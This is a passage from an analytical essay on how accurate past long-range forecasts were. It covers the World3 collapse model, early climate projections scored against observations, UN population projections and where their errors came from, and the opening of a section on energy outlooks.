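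The 2023 recalibration was a sharper test because it put the peak of industrial output at about the time of publication. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), Berndt Warm reran it and compared it with world motor vehicle production. He reports that the model showed a severe slump by 2025 and that none had occurred. He suspected that the pandemic had distorted the economic data, and raised the initial resource stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes to match vehicle production. At 4 percent growth, the larger stock would last a little over four years longer.

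His explanation may be correct, but a modeller who enlarges the stock whenever a date passes can never be proved wrong. A fair test would fix the stock in advance and name the year by which output must fall. The model's defenders disagree about how far to trust the dates. Nebel and colleagues consider their model valid only for the rising part of the curves, because social and economic relationships would change in a collapse. Bardi has long said that such models are not predictions, but now thinks they can begin to serve as predictions as the projected events approach (*Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, 2025). Warm tried three values for the resource stock and found that vehicle production could still follow any of the three resulting curves, depending on what happens between 2026 and 2028.

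## Early climate models: separating wrong inputs from wrong physics

World3 calculates nearly everything internally, so a scorer can seldom tell where an error began. An early climate model depends mainly on one outside input, the future amount of greenhouse gas in the air, and scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since before the first projections. A scorer can therefore estimate how much of an error came from the assumed amount of gas and how much from the model's response to it.

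### From carbon dioxide to warming

A modeller first converts the gas concentration into a forcing, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. For carbon dioxide, the usual formula is

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the later one. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same forcing, about 3.7 watts.

The modeller then converts forcing into temperature. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which eventually restores the balance, but in the meantime some of the extra heat goes into the deep ocean. When forcing rises slowly and steadily, a good approximation is

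warming = forcing / (λ + κ)

where λ is the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming and κ is the heat passing into the deep ocean per degree. Once the ocean has caught up, κ drops out. The warming from doubled carbon dioxide is then 3.7/λ, the equilibrium climate sensitivity. If λ is 1.2, this is about 3°C. With κ at 0.7, the planet has warmed by only 1.9°C when the concentration reaches double, and this lower figure is the transient climate response. Feedbacks change λ. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and according to *Greenhouse Warming Research*, a US government laboratory's history of early models, this doubled the sensitivity of one of them.

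Wallace Broecker of Columbia University published one of the simplest models in 1975. It assumed that carbon dioxide is the only influence on temperature, that half of all emissions stay in the air, that fossil fuel use grows by 3 percent a year after 1975, and that each 10 percent rise in carbon dioxide warms the world by 0.3°C (Appell 2011, *Wallace Broecker's amazing 1975 paper*). Broecker also ignored the ocean's delay, which amounts to setting κ to zero.

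*How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017) puts Broecker's sensitivity at 2.4°C. Broecker expected 373 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 and 424 in 2016, and the observed figures were 370 and 404. At that sensitivity, his concentrations give 0.44°C of warming over those 16 years, while the observed ones give 0.31°C. Nearly a third of his projected warming for the period therefore came from assuming too much carbon dioxide.

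### Two tests of 17 projections

Hausfather and colleagues tested their 17 projections, from early papers and the first three IPCC reports, in this way. They first compared the rate of warming over time in each projection with the observed rate. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, using a measure they call the implied transient climate response:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. ΔT/ΔF is the slope of a straight line fitted to temperature plotted against forcing. Multiplying by 3.7 only converts that slope into degrees per doubling. If the world warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied response is 1.85°C per doubling.

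They left out volcanoes and the sun because an eruption changes the forcing much faster than the temperature can respond. The actual forcing is uncertain, mostly because of aerosols, the airborne particles that cool the planet, so they combined 1,000 estimates of it with five temperature records. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

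Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on warming over time. Four of the others were too warm and three too cool. After allowing for forcing, 14 were consistent. The average skill score against "no change" was 0.69 on both measures, counting the 2007 IPCC projection that the main analysis leaves out. These are some of the individual scores:

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill after allowing for forcing |
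|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 1995 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections overstates how much the correction favoured the models. Of the 17 skill scores, eight rose, eight fell and one stayed the same. More projections counted as consistent partly because uncertainty about the forcing widens the intervals. The skill score for Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection fell from 0.84 to 0.51, with a range from −0.11 to 0.94, but the projection still counted as consistent. The correction is more useful for finding out what went wrong in a particular projection than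 for judging the models as a group.

### Hansen's 1988 projections

The best-known case is the model in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988). It divided the atmosphere into nine layers of boxes, each 8 degrees of latitude by 10 degrees of longitude, and held the ocean's horizontal heat transport fixed. Hansen's team ran it with exponential growth in emissions (Scenario A), slower growth (Scenario B) and cuts drastic enough to level off the forcing after 2000 (Scenario C). The results featured in testimony to the US Congress that year.

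Between 1988 and 2017, Scenario B warmed about 54 percent faster than observed, while its forcing grew 27 percent faster. Its carbon dioxide concentration was nearly right, at 401 parts per million in 2016 against an observed 404. The excess forcing came mostly from methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

To separate input errors from physics errors, we can express warming rates as multiples of the observed rate. Scenario B's rate is then 1.54, an error of 0.54, while a forecast of no change has an error of 1.

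raw skill = 1 − (1.54 − 1) / 1 = 0.46

Dividing by the excess forcing gives the model's warming per unit of forcing, relative to the world's:

1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

corrected skill = 1 − (1.21 − 1) / 1 = 0.79

The published scores, which are medians over many versions of the observations, are 0.48 and 0.79.

Hausfather and colleagues conclude that mismatched forcing largely explains the excess warming. For Scenario B, this overstates the role of forcing a little, because the remaining factor of 1.21 is almost as large as the forcing error of 1.27. The model had a sensitivity of 4.2°C, which is high by modern standards. Allowing for the 7 percent gap between modelled air temperatures and the combined land and sea record lowers the remaining factor to about 1.13.

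The first IPCC projection, from 1990, warmed too fast entirely because of its inputs. Its forcing grew 55 percent too fast, and its raw skill of 0.63 implies that it warmed about 37 percent too fast. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore slightly too low, at 0.88 of the observed figure (1.37/1.55). The mid-range scenario in the second IPCC report had almost exactly the right carbon dioxide concentration for 2016, 405 parts per million, but Hausfather found that it warmed 28 percent too slowly from 1990 to 2016. He attributes this partly to a low assumed sensitivity of 2.5°C.

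### Where the correction fails

Hansen's three scenarios came from one model, so their implied responses should match, but they differ widely. The calculation above gives 1.21 times the observed response for Scenario B and about 0.82 times (1.62/1.97) for Scenario A, whose forcing grew 97 percent too fast. Scenario C's implied response was so far above the observed one that it failed the consistency test, and its skill fell from 0.66 to 0.28.

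The differences arise because the ocean warms slowly. In Scenario A, the forcing climbs so quickly that the temperature lags further behind it than usual. In Scenario C, the forcing stops rising after 2000 but the ocean is still responding to the earlier increase, so the temperature keeps rising with almost no change in forcing to divide it by. Gavin Schmidt accepts that the correction works poorly in this case, though his team's choice of method made little difference when the forcing was nearly linear. In most of the other projections, forcing grew no more than 1.3 times as fast as the best estimate of the actual forcing.

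Rerunning the old model with the greenhouse gas levels that actually occurred would account for the delay in warming, but this requires code that still works. Dividing the model's output by its input is quicker, but it is reliable only if the output responds promptly and in proportion to the input. The same condition applies when the output is AI capability and the input is computing power.

### Errors that cancelled

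J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection has the second-highest raw score of the 17 and one of the lowest corrected scores. Mitchell, Manabe, Broecker and George Benton all assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once to a new forcing, which made their models respond too strongly. They also counted only carbon dioxide, omitting methane, halocarbons and other gases, which made the forcing too weak. These errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

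The climate researcher Nic Lewis estimated the size of the cancellation in a comment attached to McKitrick (2020), a critique of the evaluation. Total forcing since 1970 has grown over 50 percent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone, so a model that used only carbon dioxide and correctly projected both its level and the temperature must have responded over 50 percent too strongly. Mitchell's corrected score of 0.41 is consistent with this, implying an excess of about 59 percent. Broecker's excess was smaller, about 28 percent, because his overestimate of carbon dioxide partly made up for the missing gases. These figures depend on the aerosol estimates. In 2017 Hausfather thought the omission made little difference because aerosol cooling had largely cancelled the warming from the other gases.

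In *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, Broecker (2017) called his own earlier analysis flawed. He had predicted that a natural cooling was about to end and that carbon dioxide would amplify the warming that followed. Warming did begin in 1976–1977, soon after he published, but he had taken the timing of the natural cycle from a Greenland ice core, and later cores didn't show the same cycles.

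Errors that cancel like this can't be relied on to keep cancelling, because nothing keeps them the same size. Broecker's projection stayed close to observed temperatures for a few decades, then rose well above them as the carbon dioxide concentration he assumed climbed above the real one.

Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection had a plain error in its physics. Their model left out an adjustment of the stratosphere and the absorption of sunlight by water vapour, so it warmed far too little and scored badly on both tests. Stephen Schneider noted the problem in 1975. He redid the calculation with Starley Thompson in 1981, and the new projection had a corrected skill of 0.82.

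### Exxon's projections and the data since 2017

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) applied the same two tests to a separate set of projections, with data to 2019. The researchers went through 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections from 1977 to 2003. Ten were consistent with the observed warming over time, and 12 were consistent after allowing for forcing. The average skill was 67 percent on both tests. Exxon scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, and the average skill of those was 72 percent before allowing for forcing and 75 percent after.

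Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but they included every projection they could find in the available documents, which left little room to pick favourable ones. The oldest projection, from 1977, did worse than a "no change" forecast on both tests. The published table gives its raw score as 22 percent, but the interval beside it, −55 to −4, and the overall average both imply −22. Exxon's own 1982 projection scored 82 percent on warming over time but only 37 percent after allowing for forcing, so errors cancelled there too.

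The 16 projections are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be. Exxon scientists took four from outside sources and developed 11 of the other 12 with academics, and all 16 came from energy balance models with similar physics. The study is better evidence of what the company knew than of whether climate models work.

Hansen's projections look better with more data. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists update every year, gives an observed trend of 0.23°C a decade from 1984 to 2025, against 0.35 for Scenario A, 0.29 for B and 0.15 for C. Scenario B's warming is now 26 percent too fast, which gives it a raw skill of about 0.74. The improvement comes partly from rapid recent warming and partly from starting in 1984, which RealClimate chose because Hansen's team ran the simulations around then.

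Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, which Hausfather wrote in December 2025, puts that recent warming at about 0.4°C a decade over the past 15 years. He suspects natural variability accounts for part of it. He also compared later generations of models with the record since 1970. Models from about 2004 simulated warming at almost exactly the observed rate, and those from about 2011 were roughly 10 percent too fast. Those from about 2020, the newest and most detailed, fit worst, at 23 percent too fast, because some were far too sensitive. Most of the years since 1970 were already past when modellers ran the simulations, so the comparison largely tests fit to history.

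### Is the record long enough?

The economist Ross McKitrick doubts that such short series can test a model's response at all. Forcing drifts steadily upwards, while temperature fluctuates around a trend, and he argues that fitting one to the other gives a false impression of precision. When he repeated the calculation with year-to-year changes, the 95 percent intervals for the observed response included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones.

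This is a good reason to distrust narrow intervals, but it isn't evidence that the models respond too strongly. Year-to-year temperature changes come mostly from events such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and are weak evidence about the slow response to greenhouse gases. McKitrick himself says that his method discards much of the information in the data.

McKitrick also objects to the starting date. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world in 1992, near the start of the period used to score Hansen's projections, which makes the later trend steeper. After removing the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, he finds an observed trend of 0.15°C a decade for 1988 to 2017, down from 0.20°C. Compared with that trend, Scenario B and the first IPCC projection warm significantly too fast, and only Scenario C matches. The comparison is uneven for Scenario B because Hansen's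 team included volcanic eruptions in that run, while McKitrick removed their effects only from the observations. If his lower trend is still right, Scenario B's corrected skill would be about 0.53 instead of 0.79.

### Is "no change" too easy to beat?

An average skill of 0.69 means that the typical error was about 31 percent of the observed warming, so a trend line with a smaller error would have beaten the average model. Drawing one was probably easy by the mid-1990s. McKitrick gives the second IPCC projection a trend of 0.13°C a decade for 1995 to 2017, against an observed 0.19°C. Any trend between 0.13°C and 0.25°C would have been more accurate, and a line fitted to the previous 25 years of temperatures very likely fell in that range.

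The models of the 1970s, by contrast, beat both a forecast of "no change" and the flat or slightly falling trend of the time, which is the most impressive part of the record. But these models also had the largest cancelling errors. Their success is therefore good evidence that carbon dioxide would warm the planet noticeably within decades, but weaker evidence that anyone then knew how much warming a given forcing would cause.

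A trend line also has no input for emissions, so it can't show what would happen if governments cut them.

### Harder variables

Average temperature is an easy target because regional errors cancel out. The geographical pattern of warming is a harder one, because it can't be inferred from a trend in global temperature. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) tested the pattern projected by a model they had published almost 30 years earlier, in which warming was concentrated in the northern hemisphere and over the continents. They compared it with the observed change between 1961–1990 and 1991–2015 and found a close match, which, according to The Independent, they had not expected.

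Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison of mid-1990s IPCC projections with 30 years of satellite data. heise online's *Climate change* reports a projected rise of 8 centimetres and an observed rise of 9. The projection's skill against "no change" is therefore about 0.89. But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so its estimate of the other contributions must have been about 1 centimetre too high. The ice-sheet error is worrying because ice sheets could add far more in future. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found good agreement region by region after filtering out natural variability, although the projections were too high in some places and too low in others.

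The record is more mixed for rainfall, winds and ocean patterns. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed 27 features of the climate. They classed 10 as successes, 7 as partial successes (the models got the direction right but not the size), 6 as discrepancies and 4 as uncertain. They warn that a failure is probably easier to publish than a success, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The models were run with observed greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanic eruptions as inputs, so wrong assumptions about future emissions can't explain the discrepancies, although errors in the historical inputs might explain some.

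The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific. In most models, the eastern side warms faster than the western side, but observations show the western side warming faster. Only 1 of 495 simulations had a trend in this difference as large as the central observed estimate. Simpson and colleagues think that excess warming in the eastern Pacific probably makes the models' global warming too high. Yet most models reproduce the long-term rise in global temperature, so something else in them may be offsetting the excess. There may be a similar problem with Arctic sea ice, because in one earlier generation of models, only the simulations that warmed the whole planet too much lost as much ice as the real Arctic did.

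## Population projections: tracing errors to births, deaths, migration and starting data

An error in a climate projection can come from the inputs or the physics, but a population projection has almost no equivalent of the physics because its equations only count people. The population at the end of a year is the population at the start, plus births and arrivals, minus deaths and departures. A demographer who knew the starting population and all the later birth, death and migration rates would get the total right, so an input-corrected comparison would give almost every projection a perfect score. It is more useful to find out which inputs were wrong, and by how much.

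### The cohort-component method

The UN and most national agencies use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman, 1998) describes the UN's version, which tracks each sex in five-year age groups. In each step, demographers apply assumed death rates, add or subtract migrants, and calculate births from the number of women of each age. Everyone then moves up one age group, and the newborns fill the youngest.

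An invented country of 100 million people shows the steps, with twenty-year age groups to keep the table short. Suppose that 98 percent of people aged 0–19 survive the next twenty years, along with 95 percent of those aged 20–39, 80 percent of those aged 40–59 and nobody older. Half of those aged 20–39 are women, and each has two children who live to the end of the step. One million migrants also join the 20–39 group in each step. After twenty years, in millions:

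- aged 0–19: 30 / 2 × 2 = 30.0
- aged 20–39: 40 × 0.98 + 1 = 40.2
- aged 40–59: 30 × 0.95 = 28.5
- aged 60–79: 20 × 0.80 = 16.0

Repeating the calculation gives the later columns.

| Age | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 40 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 30.4 |
| 20–39 | 30 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| 40–59 | 20 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 60–79 | 10 | 16.0 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
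| Total | 100 | 115 | 132 | 130 |

The population grows by almost a third in forty years, although two children per woman is not quite enough to replace the parents. Even without the migrants it would reach 129 million. Demographers call this population momentum. The country starts with many children and few old people, so for decades many people are having children and relatively few are dying. Momentum also works in reverse, so a country with few children will keep shrinking for some time after its birth rate recovers.

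### Why twenty years is easier than fifty

Now suppose that women in this country have 1.5 children each and not the two that the demographer assumed. The projection is then too high by these amounts:

| Group | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 20 and over | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| Whole population | 7% | 15% | 30% |

The projected number of adults after twenty years is exactly right, because all of them were alive when the demographer made the projection. But the projected number of children is a third too high, so a school planner relying on it would plan for too many pupils. By the sixtieth year the error has compounded, because the projection also includes children of people who were never born.

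Real populations turn over at a similar pace. The National Research Council cites World Bank projections from 1998 in which about half of the people then alive would still be living in 2050 and make up a third of the world's population. The other two-thirds depended on births that had not yet happened.

### The record for the whole world

The UN's projections of world population have been close. The National Research Council compared the projections for 2000 in editions from 1958 onwards with the estimate for that year and found an average error of 2.8 percent. The errors ranged from 1 percent for the 1996 edition to 7 percent for the 1968 edition, the only one above 4 percent. All the projections were too high, largely because fertility in several countries fell faster in the 1990s than earlier trends suggested.

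Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares UN projections since the 1968 edition with more recent estimates. Most were within 1 or 2 percent, and none missed by more than 5 percent. The 5 percent maximum conflicts with the 7 percent error for the 1968 edition, probably in part because the UN has since raised its estimate of the population in 2000.

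The UN's first projections, from the early 1950s, did much worse. According to Keilman, they assumed too little growth and underestimated China's starting population by about 100 million, an error revealed by the 1953 Chinese census.

The 1958 edition, which looks the most successful, was accurate largely because its errors in births and deaths offset each other. Its error for 2000 was 3.6 percent, while a forecast of no change from the 1950 population of about 2.5 billion would have missed by nearly 60 percent, so its skill score is about 0.94. But Keilman found that between 1950 and 1990 its death rate was too high by an average of 0.70 percentage points, and its birth rate by 0.55. For the late 1980s, it projected that 1.7 percent of the world's people would die each year, but the actual figure was about 0.9 percent. Correcting only the death rate would have made the projection much less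 accurate, because 0.70 points of extra annual growth for forty years multiplies the 1990 total by e^(0.0070 × 40), or 1.32.

### Single countries and longer projections

The errors for single countries are much larger. The National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000) checks nine sets of country projections by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau. It also tests two baseline forecasts, one that holds population constant and one that continues the growth rate of the previous five years. The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors.

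| Years ahead | Published projections | No change | Past growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 17.4 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 30.6 | 14.5 |
| 25 | 14.2 | 36.2 | 18.9 |
| 30 | 17.2 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

A direct comparison with simple baselines is unfair to the demographers. The baselines start from population estimates made in 1998 using later censuses, while the published projections started from contemporary figures that were wrong by an average of 3.3 percent. Without an adjustment for this difference, the projections were less accurate than constant growth for the first ten years, about as accurate at fifteen, and had a skill score of only 0.16 at twenty. After adjusting for it, the researchers found that the twenty-year projections had about a third of the error of "no change" and two-thirds of the error of constant growth, for skill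 scores of roughly 0.67 and 0.35. The constant-growth baseline still has an advantage after the adjustment, because it uses a past growth rate that nobody knew so accurately at the time.

Errors varied widely around the average. Ten years ahead, projections for eight countries in ten were within 10 percent of the later estimate. Thirty years ahead, one projection in ten was more than 30 percent too high and one in ten was more than 20 percent too low. Errors were smaller for large countries. The National Research Council gives an average twenty-year error of 4 percent for countries of at least 100 million people and 19 percent for those under one million, where a single wave of migration can noticeably change the total. It found only weak signs that demographers had improved since the 1970s. Recent projections look more accurate mainly because their errors have had less time to grow.

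Errors are also largest for the youngest and oldest age groups. In fifteen-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people aged 80 or over. For people between about 15 and 64, regional errors stayed within 2 percent. One would expect this pattern when most of the adults are already alive when the projection is made, and births then fall faster and old people live longer than projected. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the UN projected too many old people because life expectancy stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s, and fell for men.

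### Dividing the error among its sources

A mistake in the starting data is easy to follow because people age one year at a time. Keilman cites an early projection for Central America that had 5 percent too many people aged 35–39 in 1950. The same 5 percent error appeared among those aged 40–44 in 1955 and 45–49 in 1960. He therefore subtracted each cohort's starting error from its later error, which leaves the part due to wrong assumptions about deaths and migration. In Asia, the subtraction more than halved the errors for people over 40, so bad starting data accounted for more of the error there than wrong assumptions did. The subtraction made little difference in Europe and Northern America, where the censuses were good.

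Rodolfo Bulatao, an editor of the National Research Council's report, later divided the error in a different way. The method of Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, uses the logarithm of the projected population divided by the actual one, because logarithms turn the separate errors into a sum:

ln(P\*/P) = ln(P₀\*/P₀) + (b\* − b)t − (d\* − d)t + (m\* − m)t

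The percentage error in a projected population is roughly the percentage error in the starting population, plus the errors that the birth, death and migration rates build up over the years. Suppose a twenty-year projection starts 3 percent too high, its yearly birth rate is too high by 2 per thousand people and its death rate by 1 per thousand, and its migration rate is correct. The starting error adds 3 percent, the birth error adds 4 percent and the death error subtracts 2 percent, so the final population is about 5 percent too high. If we ignore the signs, the same errors add up to 9 percent.

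Bulatao applied this to 4,062 country projections. The shares in the table are averages of the shares in each projection, so they differ slightly from shares calculated from the first column.

| Source of error | Average size, ignoring signs | Share of error | Share after opposite errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 0.029 | 22% | 23% |
| Births | 0.034 | 31% | 33% |
| Deaths | 0.018 | 17% | 14% |
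| Net migration | 0.039 | 30% | 31% |

Demographers predict migration badly, so it accounts for a large share of the error even though most countries have little migration. The National Research Council found that projections got the direction of net migration right in only 60 percent of cases and completely missed the movement of workers to the oil states of the Persian Gulf.

The mix of error sources changes with the length of the projection. The Council estimates that the starting population explains at least 60 percent of the bias in a five-year projection, about 20 percent at twenty years and 10 percent at thirty. The starting population matters less in short projections under Bulatao's method, but in both analyses its role shrinks over longer projections while errors in fertility grow.

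Demographers also start with wrong rates, because the latest figures for births, deaths and migration are often several years old. In its 1988 edition, the UN put world life expectancy for 1985–1990 at 61.5 years, and two years later it revised this to 63.9. Keilman's later data give 63.0. Bulatao found that errors in the starting rates and starting population together made up half of the total error even in thirty-year projections, with mistakes about the trend making up the other half.

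### How errors cancel

The average country projection in Bulatao's sample missed the final population by 7 percent, but its component errors add up to 13 percent if none are allowed to cancel. Much of the cancelling was between births and deaths. Demographers projected too many of both in 41 percent of cases and too few of both in another 20 percent. A likely reason is that economic development lowers both rates, so a demographer who underestimates development will expect too many births and too many deaths. The projected total can then look accurate even though the numbers of young and old people are wrong.

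Errors in different places also cancel out. Data For India's *Population projections and their track record* reports that the UN's projections five or six years ahead came within about one percentage point of India's last three censuses. Yet the Indian government's 2006 projections for 2011 were more than 6 percent too low for the states of Tamil Nadu and Bihar.

Errors for individual countries have partly cancelled out in the world total, but much of this has been luck. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people where demographers had expected 123 million, so earlier projections had started far too high. Several of the same projections started too low for China. In the World Bank's 1990 projections for five years ahead, China's error lowered the world total by 6.3 per thousand and Nigeria's raised it by 5.7. The two errors were unrelated, and Bulatao warns that future world projections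 could become less accurate simply because errors like these stop offsetting each other. China, India, Nigeria and the United States account for almost 40 percent of the absolute error in world projections, so a few countries can determine how accurate the world total is.

Unlike errors in births, deaths and starting data, errors in migration must cancel out in the world total. If demographers project too little migration from Mexico to the United States, their population projection will be too high for Mexico and too low for the United States, but the world total will not change.

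### The expected recovery from very low fertility

Errors don't cancel out across countries when demographers make the same mistake in many of them at once. Since about 2000, demographers have repeatedly expected very low birth rates to recover. They measure fertility with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at a single year's birth rates. Where few people die young, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population steady in the long run.

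Basten (2013), in *Re-Examining the Fertility Assumptions for Pacific Asia*, sets out how the UN handled countries below that level. In the 2008 edition, nearly every country converged on a rate of 1.85 by 2050. For the 2010 edition the UN adopted a statistical model in which fertility drifts back towards 2.1:

next rate = 2.1 + ρ × (current rate − 2.1) + a random change

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9 for each five-year step, an illustrative value, a country at 1.2 reaches about 1.7 after forty years. The random changes average out to nothing, so the central projection for any country below 2.1 has to go up. Data can affect how fast it rises, but the direction follows from the choice of 2.1.

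The UN had reasons for this. Fertility had recovered from very low levels in many European countries. Part of the earlier fall came from women having children later, which lowers the yearly rate for a while even if they end up having as many. The UN also claimed support from East Asia. It had just extended its projections from 2050 to 2100 and assumed that populations would stabilise within three or four generations, which they can't do at 1.3 children per woman.

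Basten considered the argument Eurocentric. Even in Europe, only Ireland was near replacement in 2009, and eleven EU countries were below 1.5 children per woman. In East Asia the strong recovery had not happened. More women were never marrying, few had children outside marriage, and housing and education were expensive. Women in Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan who had put off having children were not making up for it later as much as Europeans had. Statisticians in the region mostly assumed lower fertility than the UN did, and Hong Kong's expected a further fall to between 0.9 and 1.0. Basten also worried that the promise of a recovery would make governments complacent.

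South Korea was the hardest case to predict. Basten's own evidence showed that South Korean women born in the 1960s had caught up at older ages about as much as women in German-speaking countries, so a recovery was a reasonable guess. But the country's fertility rate fell from 1.22 in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019. Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024), a blog post that plots the UN's projections against the actual rate, shows that the 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 editions all projected an almost immediate rise. The 2019 edition projected a slight further fall before the rise, and the 2022 edition was also too high.

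South Korea's own statistics agency made the same mistake. Its projections for 2010 to 2060 put the 2022 fertility rate at 1.37, or 1.00 in the low variant, according to the Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. The actual rate was 0.78, according to CNN's *South Korea to see population plummet to 1970s levels, government says*. The agency then lowered its forecast for 2025 to 0.65. Our World in Data's *South Korea’s population is set to shrink* (2026) gives the latest rate as 0.75, so the agency may have overcorrected.

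The United Nations published the current, twenty-eighth edition of its projections in 2024. It still assumes that South Korea's fertility will recover, but the recovery is much weaker, from 0.7 births per woman to 1.0 by mid-century and 1.3 by 2100. On that assumption, the population falls from 52 million to about 22 million by 2100. According to Global Issues' *The Country with the Lowest Fertility?* (2025), it would fall to 17 million if fertility stayed at its current level. The assumed recovery therefore adds about 5 million people, or almost 30 percent.

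The effect takes decades to show in the total population. The Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'... "Youth Population Halved by 2040"* reports that South Korea's parliamentary budget office dropped the recovery from its own projection. The office still expected the population to shrink by only 5 percent between 2020 and 2040, but it expected the number of children under 15 to halve.

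The evidence that the UN is biased everywhere is weaker. The blog post includes six countries because their fertility had fallen the most, so the UN's projections for them were almost certain to be too high. India, China and the United States, included for their size, are better evidence, and they show the same kind of error. But a commenter points out that the post omits the countries where most future births will take place, and says that fertility in most of them has fallen less than the UN expected. If so, errors in different countries still partly cancel out. The UN has also projected fertility too low in the past. Keilman found that China's birth rates were higher than projected in six UN editions from the late 1970s and the 1980s.

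The United Nations (2024) projects a world population of 10.2 billion in 2100, about 700 million fewer than it projected a decade earlier. It expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion, in 2056, in a paper covered by 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any.

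This kind of trend can't continue forever, and the data can't show where it will stop. *Long-term population projections* (2024) handles the uncertainty with separate scenarios, some in which fertility stays below replacement and others in which it recovers. Momentum will keep the UN's projected world total fairly close to the economists' for some years, so birth rates will test the two projections sooner than population will.

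## Energy outlooks: errors that recur from one edition to the next

Energy agencies publish a new long-range outlook almost every year, so they have many chances to correct their errors, but some errors persisted for a decade or more. Each outlook also projects many quantities, such as coal use and solar capacity, so a scorer can check whether the components of an accurate total were also accurate.

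### Building an energy outlook

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) uses a large computer model, the National Energy Modeling System, for its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) describes the main inputs: an economic growth projection bought from an outside firm, EIA's own path for the world oil price, existing laws, and cost estimates for each kind of power plant. The model then projects how much energy homes, businesses, factories and vehicles will use and which fuels will supply it. The main version, called the Reference case, assumes that laws never change and tax credits expire on schedule.

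Modellers often also limit how fast an energy source can grow. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, energy researcher Jonathan Koomey recalls studying how EIA's model treated wind power in the 1999 edition. He and his colleagues found three levels of limits, which held back wind power even with a high carbon tax.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes several scenarios that differ mainly in policy. Existing measures lapse on their expiry dates in the Current Policies Scenario, while governments renew them in the New Policies Scenario, which the agency later renamed Stated Policies. More ambitious scenarios start from a climate goal and work backwards to the energy system that would meet it. The best known of these, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, first appeared in 2021.

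### Lining up the editions

To compare editions, a scorer puts each edition in a row and each target year in a column. Reading down a column shows how the projection for that year changed between editions. To see how errors grow, the scorer regroups them by the number of years ahead. The table groups errors this way for EIA's projections of US electricity sales, counting years ahead from the first year in each edition. Errors are in percent and are positive where the projection was too high.

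| Edition | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 15 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | −6.9 | −7.6 | −8.8 |
| 1998 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 8.1 |
| 2002 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 23.1 |
| 2006 | 5.9 | 15.4 | 24.5 |
| 2010 | 3.0 | 7.7 | – |
| 2014 | 1.9 | – | – |

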